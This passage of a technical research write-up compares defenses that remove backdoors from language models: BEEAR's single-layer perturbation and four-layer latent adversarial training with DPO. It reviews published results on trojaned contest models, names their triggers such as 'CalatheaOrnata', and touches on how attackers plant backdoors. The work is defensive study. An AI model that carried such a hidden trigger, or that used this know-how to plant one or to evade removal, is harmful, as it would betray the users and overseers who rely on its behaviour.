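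The two methods differ in more than the layer they perturb, so this comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from using a middle layer. The token search perturbs the input and can use only real tokens, while BEEAR perturbs layer 9 and can use any vector. Testing an adversary that adds arbitrary vectors to the input embeddings would separate the two effects. SANDE comes close, and its soft tokens removed backdoors equally well from several positions. Much of the token search's difficulty may therefore come from the restriction to real tokens, which also accounts for much of its running time.

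### How uniform is the shift?

BEEAR depends on the trigger causing nearly the same shift on every prompt. The original evidence for this is a set of PCA plots at one layer, which can make the shifts look more alike than they are. PCA plots show only the few directions with the most variation, so they leave out differences spread thinly over thousands of other directions.

Suppose the shift on each prompt is a shared vector of length 10 plus a random part that differs from prompt to prompt, with a standard deviation of 0.5 along each of 4,096 axes. In the plot, the two groups would be 10 units apart and the random part would blur them by only 0.5, so the shift would look almost perfectly uniform. But the random part has a total length of about $0.5\sqrt{4096} = 32$, over three times that of the shared vector. The cosine similarity between two prompts' shifts, which is 1 for the same direction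 and 0 for a right angle, would be only

$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 32^2} \approx 0.09.$$

A better test would compute the shift $s^l(x)$ at the last position for many prompts and report

$$U^l = \frac{\big\lVert \frac{1}{n}\sum_i s^l(x_i)\big\rVert^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lVert s^l(x_i)\rVert^2}$$

for every layer. This is 1 if all the shifts are identical and close to 0 if they point in unrelated directions. In the invented example it is about 0.09 for a large number of prompts.

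*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* comes closest to such a test. Its researchers planted two jailbreak backdoors in the same model, averaged the shift each trigger caused at the last token over 50 prompts, and compared the two averages at every layer. In the lower layers, the similarity depended on the kinds of trigger. From the middle layers onward, the cosine similarity was 0.8–1.0 for two triggers of the same kind, such as two inserted strings, and mostly 0.6–0.8 for an inserted word paired with a writing style or sentence structure.

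This result supports perturbing a middle layer over an early one, but it doesn't show that one trigger causes similar shifts on different prompts, which BEEAR requires. The experiment shows that different triggers cause similar average shifts, and averaging removes whatever varies between prompts. The researchers also compared shifts on individual prompts, but only between two triggers on the same prompt.

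BEEAR may still work even if the shifts vary a good deal, provided the later layers respond mainly to the part the shifts have in common. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* gives some support for this, since it disabled most backdoors by removing one average direction per layer. In a Gemma model with a refusal backdoor, the average shift also became clearer from the middle layers on. However, these averages cover the response tokens, while BEEAR perturbs the end of the prompt.

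Even if the backdoor's shift were uniform, BEEAR's search might not find it. In another experiment, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* compared both triggers with a jailbreak string found by GCG, using 16 prompts selected because all three led to very similar answers. The two triggers' shifts resembled each other more than either resembled the string's shift, especially in the middle and later layers. Different shifts can therefore lead to the same harmful answer, and rewarding an adversary only for producing "Sure" does not favor the backdoor's shift over the others.

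### Later tests on other models

Three studies from 2026 ran BEEAR on newer models. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* used layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, which lies within the recommended range, and compared BEEAR with plain fine-tuning on refusals. The table shows the ASR on 99 harmful requests, from a single run of each treatment:

| Trigger | No treatment | Fine-tuning on refusals | BEEAR | MT-Bench before and after BEEAR |
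|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 8% | 5.30, 1.59 |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 59% | 5.21, 4.74 |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 16% | 5.04, 4.56 |

BEEAR beat plain fine-tuning on all three backdoors, so the perturbation probably contributes something beyond the extra training in refusing. But it left the model with the random-string trigger nearly useless, with a score of 1.59. On the sentence-structure trigger, plain fine-tuning achieved most of the improvement. BEEAR mostly failed to remove the Shakespearean trigger, even though that trigger's average shift in the middle layers resembles those of other triggers. Choosing a layer from the right range therefore does not ensure a good result.

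The second study, by Zeng, Niu and colleagues, found that BEEAR's success, like CROW's, depended on whether the attacker had changed the labels. On Llama-3.1-8B, BEEAR lowered the average ASR to 17% for backdoors planted with changed labels, but left it at about 90% when the attacker had kept the original labels. CROW's results were almost the same although it perturbs the input embeddings, so if BEEAR was run at its usual depth, how the attacker planted these backdoors mattered far more than where the perturbation was applied. The identical starting ASRs mentioned earlier are one reason for caution about this study's figures. Another is that it gives the ASR before treatment for one backdoor in the Llama model as 82% in one place and 61% in another.

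Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested BEEAR on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Against a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) on AdvBench from 52% to 0% in one Qwen model and from 21% to 1% in another. It barely changed the ASR of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and lowered that of a 3-billion-parameter one only from 88% to 55%. In an instruction-tuned version of the larger Llama model, the backdoor rarely worked even before BEEAR was applied, with an ASR of 2%. BEEAR raised this to 4%, and it raised the ASR on a second set of harmful requests by 20 points.

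Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that BEEAR needs a model that already refuses reliably. The examples of good behaviour are the model's own answers to harmful requests, so if the model rarely refuses, the outer step has few refusals to reinforce. This would explain the failures on the two Llama models without safety training, but one of the Qwen models on which BEEAR succeeded also lacked safety training.

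They also tested backdoors that make a model refuse harmless requests. Training against a push toward "Sure" should not help against these, because it teaches the model to refuse more. As expected, BEEAR had little effect on the Llama models, but it cut the ASR of a Qwen model by 39 points. Zeng and colleagues had warned that the method may not work when the defender's idea of bad behaviour differs greatly from the attacker's. The survey also reports that a later backdoor design made BEEAR much less effective.

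## Perturbing four layers at once: targeted latent adversarial training with DPO

BEEAR works well only if the defender picks a suitable layer, and the sweep that suggested layers 9 to 12 required the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed four layers of Llama-2-7B at once, which should make the choice of any one layer matter less. Their adversary is targeted, like BEEAR's, but computes a separate perturbation for each prompt, as in the untargeted experiments by Casper and colleagues.

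### An adversary with flipped labels

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the likelihood of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen reference model, and needs no separate reward model.

The pairs came from Anthropic-HH, which Casper and colleagues also used. In its "harmless" part, $y_i$ is the answer people preferred for prompt $x_i$ and $\tilde{y}_i$ is the more harmful one. The defender therefore needs general examples of harmful text, but no examples of the model's output when the trigger is present.

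The adversary uses the same loss as the model with the labels swapped. Let

$$m_i = \beta\left[\log\frac{P_\theta(\tilde{y}_i\mid x_i,\delta_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(\tilde{y}_i\mid x_i)} \;-\; \log\frac{P_\theta(y_i\mid x_i,\delta_i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x_i)}\right]$$

measure how far the perturbed model has moved toward the harmful answer, with $\beta$ a constant that sets the scale. The adversary minimises $-\log\sigma(m_i)$ and the model minimises $-\log\sigma(-m_i)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

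At the start of training, with no perturbation, $m_i$ is 0 and both losses are 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1, and a perturbation makes the harmful answer 1,000 times as likely as under the reference model and the harmless answer a thousandth as likely. Then $m_i$ is 1.4, the adversary's loss falls to 0.22 and the model's loss rises to 1.6. The outer step updates the weights to reduce the model's loss with the perturbation in place.

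Sheshadri and colleagues add a perturbation after layers 4, 12, 20 and 28, at the positions of the prompt only. Writing $F_{5\to12}$ for layers 5 to 12, and so on, the model computes

$$\tilde{h}^{4} = h^{4}+\delta^{4}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{12} = F_{5\to12}(\tilde{h}^{4})+\delta^{12},$$
$$\tilde{h}^{20} = F_{13\to20}(\tilde{h}^{12})+\delta^{20}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{28} = F_{21\to28}(\tilde{h}^{20})+\delta^{28},$$

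and each $\delta^l$ has its own bound. The adversary optimises all four together. For a 50-token prompt it can adjust 4 × 50 × 4,096 = 819,200 numbers, while BEEAR's perturbation has 20,480 and must work on every prompt.

The four layers are the midpoints of the network's four quarters. They include layer 4, which Casper and colleagues had chosen, and layer 12, the last of the four best layers in the BEEAR sweep.

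Training ran for 1,024 steps with 16 examples per step. To keep the model useful, the researchers mixed in ordinary DPO, without perturbations, on the "helpful" part of the same dataset. They also ran everything a second time with approximate triggers, reconstructed by one of the teams in the trigger-hunting contest, in the training prompts. This version simulates a defender who has partly found the trigger.

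### Results on all five contest models

The table shows the clean reward model's average score on prompts with the real trigger. Higher is safer, and the treated models' scores are averages of five runs.

| Trigger | No treatment | DPO | DPO with LAT | DPO, approximate trigger | DPO with LAT, approximate trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `CalatheaOrnata` | −12.10 | −12.71 | 1.56 | −12.74 | 2.43 |
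| Digits and symbols | −12.90 | −8.71 | 2.66 | −4.18 | 3.75 |
| `SpyL4bb` | −6.95 | −1.27 | 2.78 | 0.59 | 3.38 |
| `ILoveAppleJuice` | −4.59 | −4.34 | 0.00 | −4.04 | 0.69 |
| `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` | −10.10 | −4.34 | 2.52 | −4.41 | 2.97 |

Sheshadri and colleagues write that DPO alone brought little or no improvement. This is true for `ILoveAppleJuice` and for `CalatheaOrnata`, whose score fell slightly. The other three scores rose by a sizeable 4 to 6 points but stayed below zero. The DPO averages for `ILoveAppleJuice` and `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` are both −4.343 although their standard errors differ, so one of these figures may be a copying error.

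DPO gives the model something to learn from every pair, because its loss starts at 0.69 even if the model already gives the harmless answer. DPO alone raised the average score on prompts without the trigger from 2.2 to 4.0, but most of that improvement did not carry over to triggered prompts. Adding the perturbations raised every triggered score by at least 4 points compared with DPO alone, and the `CalatheaOrnata` score by 14.

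DPO with approximate triggers in the prompts, but no perturbations, did worse than LAT without the triggers on all five models. Combining the two worked best, perhaps because an approximate trigger partly activates the detectors, so the perturbation doesn't have to activate them as much.

The gap between prompts with and without the trigger also narrowed. After DPO with LAT, it was between 1.1 and 1.7 points in four of the models, down from between 8 and 15. With approximate triggers, it was between 0.3 and 0.8. In the `ILoveAppleJuice` model, the gap fell only from 8.0 to 3.9, and with approximate triggers it was no lower than 3.4.

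Average scores do not show how often a backdoor still works. For a rough idea, suppose that on each triggered prompt the backdoor either works as well as it did before treatment or not at all. The share $p$ of prompts on which it works is then

$$p = \frac{r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{trig}}}{r_{\text{clean}} - r_{\text{before}}},$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ and $r_{\text{trig}}$ are the scores after treatment without and with the trigger, and $r_{\text{before}}$ is the triggered score before treatment. This gives about 10% for four of the models and 46% for `ILoveAppleJuice`. The real shares could be quite different if treatment made many answers slightly less harmful instead of making most of them safe.

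It is unclear why `ILoveAppleJuice` was so much harder to remove. Its backdoor had the mildest effect of the five before treatment, so strength is not the reason. The trigger is made of ordinary English words, but that is not a good explanation either, because `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` is too.

### The cost in ability

Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, were 0.464 before treatment and 0.464–0.466 after DPO. They were 0.457–0.460 with LAT, and 0.456–0.458 with LAT and approximate triggers, except for the `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` model, which fell to 0.441. Sheshadri and colleagues report that LAT lowers scores by less than one percentage point compared with DPO. That holds for all five models without approximate triggers, but the `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` model lost 2.3 points with them. Each score comes from one trained model, so the larger loss could be the result of a single bad run.

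MMLU scores may not reflect all of the damage. In the same paper's experiments on jailbreaks, adding LAT to another form of adversarial training raised the MMLU score of Llama-2-7B-chat from 0.448 to 0.454 but lowered its MT-Bench score from 0.622 to 0.586, on a scale from 0 to 1. The backdoor experiment did not include MT-Bench or a count of refusals of harmless requests.

It also did not include further fine-tuning after the treatment, which would show whether the backdoors come back. The paper did include a similar test for unlearning, which means making a model lose dangerous knowledge. LAT made the unlearning more durable, but more than half of it was still easy to undo. Training repeatedly on just two examples of the unlearned material recovered 60% of the lost performance on average in models treated with LAT, compared with 75% in models treated without it.

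Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that LAT could solve the Sleeper Agents problem. The contest models support this only in part, because they produce openly harmful answers of the kind found in the defender's training data. If a model instead inserted subtle vulnerabilities into code, the defender would first have to guess that it did so.

### Are four layers better than one?

The evidence for perturbing several layers is one sentence in the paper's methods section, which says that this "typically yielded better results" than perturbing a single layer. The researchers tried various choices and settled on four evenly spaced layers. Neither the paper nor its appendices contain an ablation comparing one layer with four, on backdoors or any other task. The sentence also covers jailbreaks, unlearning and backdoors together, so "typically" may not describe the backdoor runs. The researchers also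 chose the bounds through sweeps, but the paper does not give the criterion. If they used triggered prompts to choose the layers or the bounds, a real defender could not repeat that choice.

The jailbreak experiments contain the nearest thing to an ablation. They compare a version of Llama-2-7B-chat trained against perturbations of the input embeddings alone with one trained against perturbations of the embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. Perturbing the extra layers lowered the success rate from 1.9% to 0.7% for GCG attacks, from 4.3% to 2.9% for attacks that write the beginning of the model's answer, and from 3.0% to 2.5% for jailbreaks that another model writes. With three runs of each version, the last two differences could easily be due to chance. So most of the benefit on jailbreaks came from perturbing a single layer, at least when that layer was the embeddings.

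If four layers do work better against backdoors, there are three plausible reasons, and they would lead a defender to different choices.

Perturbing four layers helps a defender who doesn't know where the model detects the trigger, because one of the layers may come soon after that point. If the trigger's signal is complete by layer 8, as in Gaperon's 8B model, the perturbation at layer 12 can imitate the signal, while the one at layer 4 can act on the components that detect the trigger. Adding layers never reduces what the adversary can reach, provided each layer keeps its bound, because the adversary can set the extra perturbations to zero.

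**A larger total perturbation.** Four perturbations of length $\epsilon$ have a combined length of $\sqrt{4\epsilon^2} = 2\epsilon$. If they point in the same direction and the layers between them pass them on unchanged, they add up to a shift of $4\epsilon$ by layer 28. Perturbing a single layer with a looser bound might then work as well as perturbing four.

A bounded perturbation at layer 4 will usually reproduce only part of the trigger's shift, and the following layers will turn the result into a state that partly resembles the trigger state. A second perturbation at layer 12 can correct some of the difference. Perturbing both layers also means that the answer's tokens attend to clean prompt states only in the first four layers, instead of the first 12 as they would with layer 12 alone. From layer 13 onwards, they attend to the corrected states.

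Combining layers can help even without a larger total. Suppose the trigger shifts the hidden state by 10 units at layer 4, and layers 5 to 12 double this shift to 20. An adversary needs a perturbation of length 10 to match the shift at layer 4 alone, or 20 at layer 12 alone. If it instead adds 8 units at layer 4 and 4 at layer 12, it also reaches 2 × 8 + 4 = 20, with a combined length of only $\sqrt{8^2+4^2} \approx 8.9$. This saving is small compared with the doubling of the total in the previous explanation.

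A few training runs could separate the three explanations. Compared with perturbing one layer with bound $\epsilon$, these designs add different advantages:

| Design | Several depths | Larger total | Correction by later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, bound 2ε | No | Yes | No |
| One of four layers, drawn at random for each batch, bound ε | Yes | No | No |
| Four layers, combined bound ε | Yes | No | Yes |
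| Four layers, bound ε each | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the first design worked as well as the last, the extra strength would explain the benefit. If choosing a layer at random worked as well as the last design, the defender could get the same protection while perturbing only one layer at a time.

A fair comparison also needs a way to match perturbation lengths across layers, since hidden states tend to be longer in later layers. Sheshadri and colleagues tried one possible method in an unlearning experiment. They rescaled the hidden states so that they varied equally in every direction, limited the perturbation's length in that rescaled space, and then converted the perturbation back. The unlearning was weaker, but the model lost less general ability. They also trained small add-on matrices instead of all the weights in this experiment, so the rescaling may not have caused either effect.

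No one appears to have published a comparison of one-layer and multi-layer perturbation against backdoors as of 2026. The comparison would take little compute, since each backdoor run took less than 12 hours on a single GPU, and Sheshadri and colleagues have released their code.

### A joint adversary may use only one layer

A bound limits how large a perturbation may be, but nothing makes the adversary use it. If a push at layer 28 is enough to make the harmful answer likely, the search has little reason to find good perturbations at layers 4 and 12 as well. The adversary's loss makes this more likely, because its gradient at each layer is

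$$\nabla_{\delta^{l}}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] = -\,\sigma(-m)\,\nabla_{\delta^{l}}\,m .$$

The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is the same for all four layers. It falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.05 once $m$ reaches 3, so when the perturbation at one layer has produced the harmful answer, the search slows to about a tenth of its initial speed at all four. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $m$ reaches 3 when the perturbation shifts the log odds by 30, which is only 0.3 per token for a pair of 100-token answers. Rescaling the steps to a fixed size would avoid the slowdown, but the search would still favour directions that make the harmful answer more likely over those that resemble the trigger.

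This is worrying at layer 28 because only four layers follow it, so the adversary can push fairly directly toward the words of the harmful answer. Jermyn excluded the last few layers because of a similar case. The model might learn to resist that push in its last four layers without changing the trigger's mechanism.

Repeated rounds of training should reduce the problem. Once the model resists the easiest attack, another layer becomes the easiest to attack, and the adversary shifts to it. Using several layers could therefore have the advantage of letting training find the useful depth without the defender knowing it beforehand. But this depends on training lasting long enough and on the model not learning a single repair that works against attacks at all four layers.

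Two simple measurements would show which layers the adversary uses: the length of each $\delta^l$ as a share of its bound, and how much $m$ falls when one of the four perturbations is set to zero. The second is more informative because a long perturbation may have little effect. The paper reports neither, so the adversary may have relied mostly on one or two of the four layers.

### A task where a single layer was best

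The same paper reports an exception to its general rule when LAT is added to representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). RMU removes dangerous knowledge from a model by training the hidden state at one layer, $l$, to match a fixed random vector on text about the dangerous subject and to stay unchanged on other text. Sheshadri and colleagues tried various combinations of layers and got the best results from perturbing only layer $l-1$, immediately before the layer where RMU applies its loss.

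In Zephyr-7B, this lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 32% to 25%, the level of guessing, and on cybersecurity from 28% to 24%. MMLU fell from 0.592 to 0.580. Adversarial perturbations one layer earlier, at $l-2$, needed a tighter bound because they otherwise prevented the unlearning altogether. The paper gives no scores for the other combinations, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

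Part of the explanation is that, as with CROW, only the layers between the perturbation and the loss can learn directly from the perturbed states. A perturbation applied after layer $l$ could not affect a loss at layer $l$. One applied at layer $l-1$ passes through exactly one layer before it reaches the loss, so it has little opportunity to grow.

For backdoors, the best layers to perturb depend on the loss, so a choice that works well with DPO may be wrong for a method that trains hidden states directly. Perturbing just before the loss can work for RMU because its loss acts on an early representation of the subject. DPO's loss acts on the model's output, so perturbing just before it would mean perturbing layer 31, after the model has computed nearly all of its answer.

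### BEEAR and four-layer LAT on the same models

Zeng and colleagues used two of the five contest models, which they call trojan-1 and trojan-5. They give `CalatheaOrnata` as the trigger of trojan-1. The contest organisers' fifth model has the trigger `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` and an average triggered score of −7.44, almost the same as the −7.50 that Zeng and colleagues measured for trojan-5 before treatment, so the two are almost certainly the same model. These are the clean reward model's scores for both methods, without approximate triggers:

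| Model | Method | With trigger, before | With trigger, after | Without trigger, after | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `CalatheaOrnata` | BEEAR, layer 9 | −12.83 | 2.71 | 2.79 | 0.08 |
| `CalatheaOrnata` | DPO with LAT, four layers | −12.10 | 1.56 | 3.08 | 1.52 |
| `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` | BEEAR, layer 9 | −7.50 | 2.75 | 2.78 | 0.03 |
| `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` | DPO with LAT, four layers | −10.10 | 2.52 | 4.01 | 1.49 |

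BEEAR does better than LAT on both models, particularly in the gap. The rough formula for $p$ gives 0.5% and 0.3% for BEEAR, compared with about 10% for LAT. By GPT-4's ratings, BEEAR's ASR is 0.8% on both models, so the formula is close, at least when a backdoor has almost disappeared.

But the table is weak evidence that one middle layer is better than four layers. Even the untreated `GlobalWarmingIsReal!` model scores 2.6 points lower in one study than in the other, which suggests that the test prompts or the way of generating answers differed. A difference of about one point after treatment could come from the same source. The methods also differ in nearly everything else:

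| | BEEAR | DPO with LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | One for all prompts | One for each prompt |
| Positions | Last five tokens of the prompt | All tokens of the prompt |
| Limit on length | Only the number and size of steps | A separate bound at each layer |
| Bad answer | "Sure" | A full harmful answer |
| Good answer | The model's own refusal | The answer people preferred |
| Outer step | Makes the good answer more likely | Makes the good answer more likely than the bad one |
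| Harmful requests in training | 400 from AdvBench | The "harmless" part of Anthropic-HH |
| Measure of usefulness | MT-Bench | MMLU |

The two adversaries have similar losses. For a single prompt and a given pair of answers, the reference model's probabilities do not depend on the perturbation, so $m$ equals BEEAR's log odds with the sign reversed, multiplied by $\beta$ and shifted by a constant. The same perturbation is therefore optimal for both, apart from any averaging over tokens. The important differences are in the answers, the bound and the requirement that BEEAR's perturbation work on every prompt.

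That requirement may explain part of BEEAR's lead. An adversary with a separate perturbation for each prompt can exploit whatever makes that prompt easy to attack, and the model can learn to resist many of these attacks without changing how it responds to the trigger. Sheshadri and colleagues themselves speculate that universal perturbations might better target the main mechanism behind a bad behaviour.

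The data probably matter too. BEEAR trained the models to refuse requests from AdvBench, which also supplied its test requests. Consistent refusals would give nearly equal scores with and without the trigger. Anthropic-HH contains more varied conversations, and the preferred answer is often not a refusal. This may be why LAT's scores without the trigger are higher, which makes the gap harder to close.

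Changing only where the perturbation goes, while keeping either method's data, answers and losses the same, would show how much the choice of layers contributes. `ILoveAppleJuice` would be the best model to start with, because four-layer LAT left much of its backdoor in place and Zeng and colleagues did not try BEEAR on it. Sheshadri and colleagues have published repaired versions of four contest models. Activation patching on these could show whether they still detect their triggers and, if so, at which layer the signal now stops.
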